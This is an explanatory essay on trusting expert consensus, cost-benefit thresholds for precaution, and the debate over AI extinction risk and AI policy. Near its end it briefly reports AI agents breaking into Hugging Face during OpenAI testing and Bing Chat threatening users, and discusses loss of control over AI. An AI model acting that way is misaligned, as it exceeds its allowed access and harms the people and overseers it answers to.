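The philosopher Jacob Stegenga accepts that diversity helps scientists gather all the evidence but doesn't think it is strictly necessary. According to Miller's later review of the debate, Stegenga thinks stricter methods of assessment can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity makes it harder for a group to constrain its judgments. He may be right about what scientists need, but a layperson can check who funds the scientists more easily than how they assess evidence.

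All three conditions come in degrees. A consensus can lack some kind of diversity and still have value, as physicists showed by developing very successful theories while excluding most women. Two methods are better than one, and a panel with one industry employee is less worrying than a panel with ten. Miller concludes that the more fully a consensus meets the conditions, the more likely it is to rest on knowledge.

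### What scientists get right, and what dissent adds

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes looks mainly at the theory the scientists agree on. In Miller's account, she lists five marks of a good theory: data support it, its predictions succeed, it survives attempts to refute it, different kinds of evidence converge on it, and it explains what people observe. She argues that the theory of human-caused climate change has all five, so the scientific consensus on it deserves trust.

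But the consensus then adds nothing to the argument. If a theory had all five marks and only a minority of scientists accepted it, Oreskes's reasoning would still support the minority view. Anyone who could check the marks wouldn't need to know how many scientists agreed. For people who can't check them, according to IAI's *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Oreskes urges trusting those who know more, looking for reliable signs of expertise such as publication in peer-reviewed journals, and not taking non-experts' disagreement seriously, especially since she finds that it is politically motivated.

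Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a small amount of dissent among experts should often make a layperson more confident in the majority view. People conform most when everyone around them agrees, so unanimity may mean that the last experts to decide just followed the rest. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that their eminent colleague René Blondlot claimed to have discovered.

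Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom are known to accept a theory. A layperson thinks there is a 1 percent chance that virtually all of the other 49 will follow the majority without thinking. Otherwise, each of the 49 has a 90 percent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. With these figures, the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the evidence is only about as strong as if 86 did.

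This is because, as with the five unanimous warnings, independent experts rarely all agree, even on something true. If the theory is true and the other 49 experts judge for themselves, there is about an 18 percent chance that exactly 95 of the 100 will accept it, but only about a 0.6 percent chance that all of them will. Followers are more likely than independent experts to end up unanimous. Suppose they do so 20 percent of the time and stop at exactly 95 only 3 percent of the time, whether or not the theory is true. A layperson who starts out 50 percent confident in the theory should then become 99.8 percent confident if 95 experts accept it, but only 79 percent confident if all 100 do.

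Dellsén also proves a general rule, which assumes that experts who judge for themselves almost never agree this widely on something false. The rule uses the ratio of the probability of a near-unanimous result to the probability of a unanimous one. Some dissent strengthens the evidence whenever this ratio is higher for independent experts judging a true theory than for followers. In the example, the ratio is 32 for the independent experts and 0.15 for the followers.

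He applies this to a study of climate research in which 97.1 percent of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, and suggests that this is plausibly better evidence than 100 percent would have been. He doesn't extend the argument to questions on which scientists could hardly be mistaken, such as whether the Earth is round. The argument also depends on where the dissent comes from. If an industry pays a few scientists to object, they will do so even when everyone else is following the crowd, so their objections are not evidence that the others think for themselves.

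Disagreement about neighbouring questions can also give outsiders a reason to trust experts on the theories they do agree about, as Dellsén (2018) argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*. American geneticists in the 1950s are a good example. According to *Atomic testing and population genetics* (1993), a thesis on the period, they were split into two camps, but the views of both camps contradicted the US Atomic Energy Commission's claims that low levels of radiation were genetically insignificant or even beneficial. Even a reader who knew that the 1956 panel had hidden its disagreements could have trusted the geneticists on that point, since the rival camps had little reason to support each other.

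### Can laypeople check?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, thinks that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can work out which scientists to trust. She suggests looking first at expertise, which she ranks from laypeople to scientists in other fields, then scientists who publish regularly in the field, and finally its leaders. She looks next at honesty, and counts conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents against a speaker.

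Her third test, whether people respond to evidence and criticism, is close to Goldman's idea of comparing how experts answer each other. Someone might claim that no fossils link one species to another, and a palaeontologist might reply with a series that runs from a four-legged land mammal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. If the first speaker just repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can still tell that he hasn't answered. Anderson also distrusts people who avoid peer review or take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts.

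Finally, the layperson checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements from leading scientific bodies. If they do, she should accept their view despite a few dissenters. If they don't yet, Anderson advises her to suspend judgment.

Anderson tried this on global warming, using only Google, Wikipedia and prominent links from there. She quickly found a survey in which 97 percent of climatologists who actively published on climate change said that human activity contributed significantly to warming, along with endorsements of the theory from 32 national science academies. She also found a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatories, only 3,697 of whom claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, it found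 one active climate researcher.

The test shows that the information was easy to find, but climate change was a favourable case. Few scientific questions have had so many surveys and official statements, and Anderson already knew which sources to believe. Google's third result belonged to a think tank that opposed the consensus. She dismissed it because of its funding and its contributors' lack of scientific training. But Neil Levy noted that sceptics dismiss climate scientists over their research grants in the same way.

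Her tests would also have misled people in the earlier cases, because they look at who is speaking and how many agree, and can miss why they agree. The 1956 geneticists were leaders in their field, and she gives a National Academy report as an example of good evidence for a consensus. A layperson in the 1970s who ranked ulcer researchers by their standing would have sided with the ones who blamed acid.

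Anderson admits that many people who could apply the tests don't. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65 percent in 2006 to 50 percent in 2010, while scientists grew more confident. She blames misleading news coverage, political segregation and people's tendency to trust experts who share their values. If she is right, the tests will mostly help people who are willing to accept an answer they didn't expect.

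### A checklist and its limits

These authors' tests reduce to seven questions that a layperson can investigate without judging the science itself:

- What exact claim do the experts accept, and do they all mean the same thing by it?
- How many different kinds of evidence support the claim, and do people who use different methods reach it?
- Do the people who agree do research in this field, or are they well known for something else?
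- Do they have different employers, funders, countries and politics?
- What would they gain or lose, in money or standing, by disagreeing?
- When a critic raises a serious objection, do they answer it and correct their mistakes?
- Do they publish their disagreements, and did the people named on a joint report approve its wording?

A consensus that does well on all seven can still be wrong, as the geneticists were about repair. Early warnings pose a more awkward problem, because a young field may do badly even when the danger it warns about is real. It has few researchers, and many of them may have trained together. They may rely on one or two methods and still disagree about definitions, and some will have joined because they were already worried about the danger.

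How much a poor result should count therefore depends on how well a young field could have done. Suppose that in mature fields 90 percent of true claims would pass the checklist and 20 percent of false ones would. If a claim we considered 50 percent likely fails, our estimate should drop to about 11 percent. In a young field, perhaps only 20 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones would pass, so the same failure should lower our estimate only to about 46 percent.

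Miller accepts this limit. When a consensus isn't based on knowledge, he says, the agreement adds no support, but the experts' reasons may still be good enough to justify their belief. Anderson's advice to suspend judgment is harder to follow when the claim is a warning, because the layperson may have to decide what to do before the field matures. In 1984, an ulcer patient who used the checklist would have found no consensus behind the bacterial theory, only a few researchers on the margins of their field. But she could have asked her doctor about Marshall, who had swallowed the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics.

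## The case for acting on the stakes before experts agree

An ulcer patient in 1984 could have tried antibiotics without deciding whether bacteria had caused her ulcer. The pills might cure her, and if bacteria weren't the cause, she would lose the price of the pills and perhaps suffer some side effects. People who want to act on the stakes apply the same reasoning to warnings of future harm. They think a precaution is worth taking when its expense and side effects are smaller than the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of that loss multiplied by its probability. On this view, experts don't have to agree that the harm is coming, or even think it more likely than not.

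### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers came to a similar view by asking when a scientist may accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, noted that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

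The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Its seriousness depends on the consequences of each error. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Toxicologists dose rats for two years and compare their tumours with those of undosed rats. A stricter test of statistical significance gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. A false alarm may lead regulators to burden industry needlessly, and a missed effect may leave the public exposed. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With only 50 rats at each dose, researchers can't detect a dose that gives cancer to one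 extra rat in a hundred.

Counting the tumours also takes judgment. A 1978 dioxin study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical became central to regulation. Pathologists later re-examined its rat liver slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and got different counts. In the paper industry's review, seven pathologists applied new standards meant to make the slides easier to classify, but they still disagreed and had to vote. An article about the review described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the recount.

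Douglas's argument affects how a layperson should interpret a lack of consensus, because scientists who worry mainly about false alarms will be slow to agree on a real danger. Those more worried about missing a danger may agree too soon.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought scientists could avoid the problem by never accepting hypotheses, only reporting how probable they are and letting other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist can't serve them both by simply approving or rejecting the batch, but can by reporting the probability.

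Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that sort of hypothesis either, but he admitted that his proposal didn't look much like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities to them.

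*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) defends the ideal on more practical grounds. Betz says scientists can hedge a finding until no reasonable doubt about it remains, for instance by giving a range or by saying only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from variables scientists barely understand to those for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

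Douglas has replied that scientists must still judge whether an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that getting this judgment wrong also has consequences. The dispute continues. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, while Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply.

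The statements that Betz considers safest can also be the least useful. If scientists say only that the chance of a disaster is between 1 and 20 percent, a government that would act at 5 percent still doesn't know whether to act. But Jeffrey's division of labour is a sensible aim even if advisers can't follow it perfectly, because the experts' authority doesn't extend to costs and values.

### The action threshold

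Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, in whatever units people use to compare losses. A precaution costs 40 and, if people take it now, prevents 80 percent of the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Never acting then has an expected cost of 1,000*p*. Acting now costs 40 whether or not the threat is real, and if it is real, a loss of 200 remains, so the expected cost is 40 + 200*p*. The two are equal when 800*p* = 40, which makes *p* 5 percent. In general, acting beats never acting when:

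probability of the harm > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

The same rule told the driver with the old timing belt when her repair would pay for itself.

At a probability of 10 percent, on average, never acting costs 100 and acting now costs 60. The precaution is worth taking even though the threat is probably not real, so people who follow the rule will often have spent the 40 for nothing. Someone who required 95 percent confidence before acting would not act even at a probability of 90 percent, and would accept an expected cost of 900 instead of 220.

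If the precaution cost 400 and worked equally well, the threshold would be 50 percent. It therefore makes more sense to require wide agreement before taking an expensive precaution than before taking a cheap one.

The rule treats a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100. Many people would pay more than that to avoid a loss they could never recover from, so their threshold for acting would be lower. People may also disagree about who should pay. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad point out that even people who accept climate science and want action disagree about which action to take, and that governments can make policy before everyone agrees on all the relevant facts.

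### What waiting costs

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but people can often wait. Suppose we will learn in a few years whether the threat is real. Someone who waits until then spends the 40 only if it is, but acting late may prevent less of the loss.

| Choice | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
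| Act now | 240 | 40 | 60 |
| Wait, and late action prevents 30 percent | 740 | 0 | 74 |
| Wait, and late action prevents 70 percent | 340 | 0 | 34 |

Waiting is a mistake if late action prevents only 30 percent of the loss, but clearly the best choice if it prevents 70 percent. The break-even point is 44 percent, where waiting and acting now both cost 60.

Being able to wait also raises the probability at which people should act immediately. Waiting saves 40 if the threat isn't real and adds to the loss if it is, so acting now is better than waiting when the odds that the threat is real exceed 40 divided by the added loss. If late action prevents 30 percent, waiting adds 500 to the loss, and the threshold is a probability of about 7 percent. If late action prevents 70 percent, waiting adds only 100, and the threshold is about 29 percent. At a probability of 6 percent, acting now is better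 than never acting but worse than waiting in both cases.

Economists worked out the theory behind this in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one analysis and Claude Henry another. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model. Someone has to decide in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period she learns how much each choice is worth. Analysts had usually replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages, and Fisher says he had done so himself. This undervalues preservation, because only someone who preserves the land in the first period can still choose between the two once she knows what each is worth.

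In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who use averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

In the worked example, suppose late action prevents 70 percent of the loss, but the person who waits learns nothing in the meantime. If the threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, she should still pay the 40 when the time comes, and her expected cost is 70. If she first learns whether the threat is real, her expected cost is 34. The information is worth the difference of 36, because it saves her the 40 in the nine cases out of ten in which the threat isn't real. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting makes sense here only if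 the chance of learning the truth in time is above about 28 percent.

Arrow and Fisher's result favoured caution because the irreversible choice was to develop the land. But many precautions are irreversible too. A power company, for example, can't recover what it spends on equipment to clean its smoke. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) treats these sunk costs as a reason to wait and lasting environmental damage as a reason to act now.

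A small change in assumptions can reverse whether it is better to act now or wait. In Pindyck's example, a $2 billion policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years people will learn whether that figure has changed to $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Adopting the policy at once would prevent $2.5 billion of damage, enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is high is better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays by 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, more of the damage is permanent, and acting now is better by $162 million.

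More uncertainty can also favour waiting. When Pindyck changes the two possible figures to $0 and $40, which leaves the average the same, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. Society still adopts the policy if the news is bad, but avoids spending $2 billion on a harmless pollutant if the news is good. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and inflexible policies often matter more than irreversible damage in such models, although he re-examines this for cases in which the damage has a tipping point. To decide when to act, people therefore need to know not only the stakes but also how well late action would work and whether they will learn anything useful before then.

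### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules under which lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protection against serious harm. Governments adopted the best-known version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls for "cost-effective" measures. Governments had already acted before the science was certain when they signed the 1987 ozone treaty.

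Principle 15 requires less than many of its supporters and critics suppose. In the worked example, officials would violate it if they refused to spend 40 until scientists were certain, but not if they refused because they put the probability at 2 percent, where the precaution would prevent an expected loss of only 16. The declaration sets no minimum level of evidence.

Some versions of the argument don't use probabilities. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Never acting could cost 1,000 and acting now could cost at most 240, so they should act now. But they should also act if the precaution costs 700, because acting would then cost at most 900, which is still less than 1,000. Both conclusions hold even if the chance of disaster is one in a million. Jeffrey discussed an equivalent rule in 1956 and called it "an unprofitable extreme of caution"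 for general use. He suspected that extreme caution was sometimes right but said that nobody had explained when.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses conditions from John Rawls to defend maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He argues that the rule is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking a chance, and would face unacceptable outcomes if they chose differently. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, not merely imagined. This makes his rule much more plausible, but a layperson will usually need experts to tell her which threats are realistic.

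The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to a strict precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle would forbid them all. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because its users notice some risks and overlook others.

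The worked example can include the risks of the precaution. If acting has a 2 percent chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000, its expected cost rises by 20, and the threshold for acting rather than never acting rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the threshold is just over 11 percent, so acting is no longer worthwhile at a probability of 10 percent. Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that counts risks on only one side, but not the threshold rule, as long as people look for a precaution's dangers as carefully as they looked for the danger that prompted it. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes.

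In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel builds a similar requirement into the principle. On his version, people who act on weak evidence of a danger must give the same weight to equally weak evidence that the remedy is dangerous. If several remedies pass this test, people should choose the cheapest effective one.

### Extreme outcomes and tiny probabilities

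Real warnings usually cover a range of possible losses. Suppose the 10 percent probability in the example consists of a 9 percent chance of losing 500 and a 1 percent chance of losing 5,500. The expected loss is still 100, but more than half of it now comes from the 1 percent chance. Adding a 0.1 percent chance of losing 100,000 doubles the expected loss.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that scientists have too few observations bearing on extreme warming to confidently rule it out. As outcomes get worse, their probability therefore falls only slowly, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. He proved that the expected harm then has no upper limit unless the analyst caps the worst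 possible loss, a result known as the dismal theorem.

Weitzman concluded that the results of cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how analysts treat the worst cases, about which they know very little. He did not conclude that societies should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and how people value avoiding ruin.

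Weitzman's more modest conclusion doesn't depend on infinite losses, and it limits what we can learn from a consensus. Experts may agree closely about the most likely amount of warming and still know little about the outcomes that matter most for the decision. Pindyck's finding that uncertainty can favour waiting doesn't contradict this, because he and Weitzman describe different kinds of uncertainty. In Pindyck's example, the average damage stays the same and people can still act later. In Weitzman's, uncertainty about the worst cases raises the expected loss, and by the time people learn the truth it may be too late to do much.

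Critics worry that this reasoning could justify almost anything. If the precaution would prevent a loss of 800 million instead of 800, the threshold falls to one in 20 million. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected gain is positive. Jeffrey had noticed a less far-fetched example in Plato. Socrates defends inquiry even though it might never produce knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort wasted by failing, inquiry is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only 0.001.

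Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff can mean overlooking a much larger combined risk. For example, if each of a thousand factories has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is almost one in a thousand.

A better response is that people can imagine many possible disasters. The 40 they spend on preventing one unlikely catastrophe isn't available for another, and there may be an equally small chance that spending it will cause a catastrophe. Without evidence that one of these possibilities is more likely than the rest, the size of the imagined loss gives them no reason to favour any particular precaution. Weitzman ran into this problem when he listed other possible catastrophes, including asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems", and admitted that he might have little more than intuition for thinking climate change was worse. The case for acting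 on the stakes is strongest when evidence puts the probability well above the threshold, and weakest when the probability is little more than a guess and the case rests entirely on the size of the loss.

### Where expert opinion comes back in

People who act before experts agree still need a probability, and most laypeople can't estimate one without help. If they ask only whether experts expect the harm to happen, they can miss a risk worth acting on. Suppose half the experts put the probability at 2 percent, below the 5 percent threshold, and the other half put it at 18 percent. There is no consensus, and nobody thinks the harm is likely. But a layperson with no reason to prefer either group could reasonably settle on something like 10 percent, which is enough to make acting better than never acting.

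How much a layperson needs to hear from experts before acting depends on how well late action would work. The layperson in the earlier example started with an estimate of 10 percent, which rose to 21 percent after one independent warning and 38 percent after two. If late action prevents only 30 percent of the loss, her threshold for acting now is about 7 percent. Her starting estimate is already above that, so she should act before hearing any warning. But if an expert studies the question and declines to warn, her estimate should fall to about 4.5 percent, which is below the threshold, and she should hold off.

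If late action prevents 70 percent, the threshold is about 29 percent, so she should wait after one warning and act after two. If the second expert just copied the first, her estimate should stay at 21 percent and she should keep waiting. People who act on the stakes therefore have reason to ask how experts came to agree. Once her estimate is above the threshold, further warnings won't change this decision, but they could justify a more expensive precaution.

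She may need different experts for the other figures, because people who can estimate the chance of a disaster may know little about what a precaution would cost, whom it might harm or how well it would work ten years later. Some critics doubt that anyone can give AI catastrophe a meaningful probability. If they are right, nobody can compare that risk with a threshold, and people who want to act on it will need a rule such as Gardiner's and a way to show that the threat is realistic.

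## The case for waiting for stronger evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can give a usable probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Any sensible reader would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who debate AI often forget to ask, because a number looks more rigorous than a worry expressed in words.

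Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may come too late. But governments can't act on every imaginable danger, and precautions hurt people too. If a state bans the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, companies and users lose something immediately, even if the danger isn't real. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who imposes such a ban therefore owes the public a better explanation than the unease of some experts. They don't object to academics or private companies using forecasts of extinction risk, because neither can restrict everyone else's freedom.

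### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates are based on similar past events, which forecasters call a *reference class*. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than humans) or lose control of it.

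The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is more hopeful about predicting unusual events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could look at comparable events such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics. They say extinction from AI differs in degree, because it is much less like anything that has happened before.

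A forecaster with a reliable theory needs less historical data. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists have also used data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the asteroid models. The resulting estimates also don't cover the risk of losing control of AI.

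A reader who commented on the essay pointed out another difference. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. Forecasters have no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecaster who gives a low probability may be assuming a lot of safety work, in which case the low figure isn't a reason to skip that work.

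Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters must rely on their own judgment. In a 2022 tournament, a fairly high estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI among AI specialists was at least 100 times a fairly low one among superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor were also unimpressed by the participants' written reasons, one of which was that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. They think nobody has yet found good grounds for giving this event a probability, though they don't object in principle to doing so for unique events.

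### Can anyone check the forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't be used to tell who is good at judging very small risks, although Goldman thought they might be the best evidence of expertise. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is clearly better, but their scores would be almost the same, because few questions concern such rare events and the second forecaster's exaggerations barely affect the score. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, before the first had a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

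Those numbers are for a very inefficient test. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck has a large effect on the comparison, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1 percent. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand would be enough. Researchers could probably collect that many about floods, industrial accidents and equipment failures. They could then test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether skill with floods carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's statistical argument is therefore weaker than they suggest, but their argument about reference classes still stands.

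Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They say there are reasons to expect underestimates too, but find these less persuasive and set them aside because they think the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to restrict freedom.

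They also suspect that the scoring rule pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates does better to report a figure near the top. More exactly, as they explain in a footnote, a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the average of the range. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that there is no danger, but thinks that otherwise the chance of disaster is 20 percent. She should report 2 percent, although she thinks the true figure is probably zero. Two percent is also the right number to compare with the threshold when deciding on a precaution, so for that purpose it isn't an exaggeration.

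### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity did. It calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense until astronomers settled the question. Nuclear war isn't one, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen.

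They doubt the danger partly because organisations test a technology on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. This fairly describes how companies adopt machines, but it assumes that people control what an AI can reach during testing. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

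Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policy to centre on *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. They favour more research on risks, early warning systems, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and rules that require developers to report harmful incidents. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something much more dangerous.

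They reject *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on downloadable models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. If only a few companies could build AI, many products would depend on the same models and share their weaknesses. In the 2000s, computer worms spread quickly because so many of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows.

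The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI and jobs, but not their account of AI's dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he answers that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this can justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may sell.

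Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), gives three marks of an extraordinary measure. It restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out such measures, but they say each mark raises the standard of justification. They are fairly relaxed about voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. But they think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and that governments should use any such delay to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

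Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments haven't done much to build resilience. It requires many agencies and organisations to spend money and work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. If officials won't do the harder work, they expect them to end up taking extraordinary measures anyway. A supporter of restrictions could fairly answer that the alternative to a restriction is then a country that has prepared very little.

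Critics have also turned the reference-class objection against Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. The writer still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. The pair openly assume that AI will follow established patterns unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Narayanan repeated the condition in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves without human help. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would quickly lead to superintelligence, because medical trials, for example, would still take years.

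Their starting assumption is reasonable, but it is a choice of reference class. Although it can support a broad expectation that change will be slow, by their own standard it can't show that the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

### How much evidence should policy need?

Other researchers focus less on forecasts than on the standard of evidence for new rules. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He also asked a group of academics for advice.

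In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count predictions, computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems fail and the history of other technologies as evidence, alongside observed harms. They don't tell California to wait for disasters, and they think AI is too young a science for policymakers to insist on evidence like medicine's randomised trials. They also warn that early decisions can be hard to undo, as they were for the internet, so a government that waits may find that others have already made the important choices. They recommend more transparency from developers, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm, but take no position on any particular bill.

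Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them depend on the industry for money or jobs. And a record without failures may be weak evidence of safety when a failure would be sudden. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and those successes made engineers less willing to heed warnings.

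Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking and what they are asking for, but it doesn't settle whether the request is reasonable, because an honest person can make it too.

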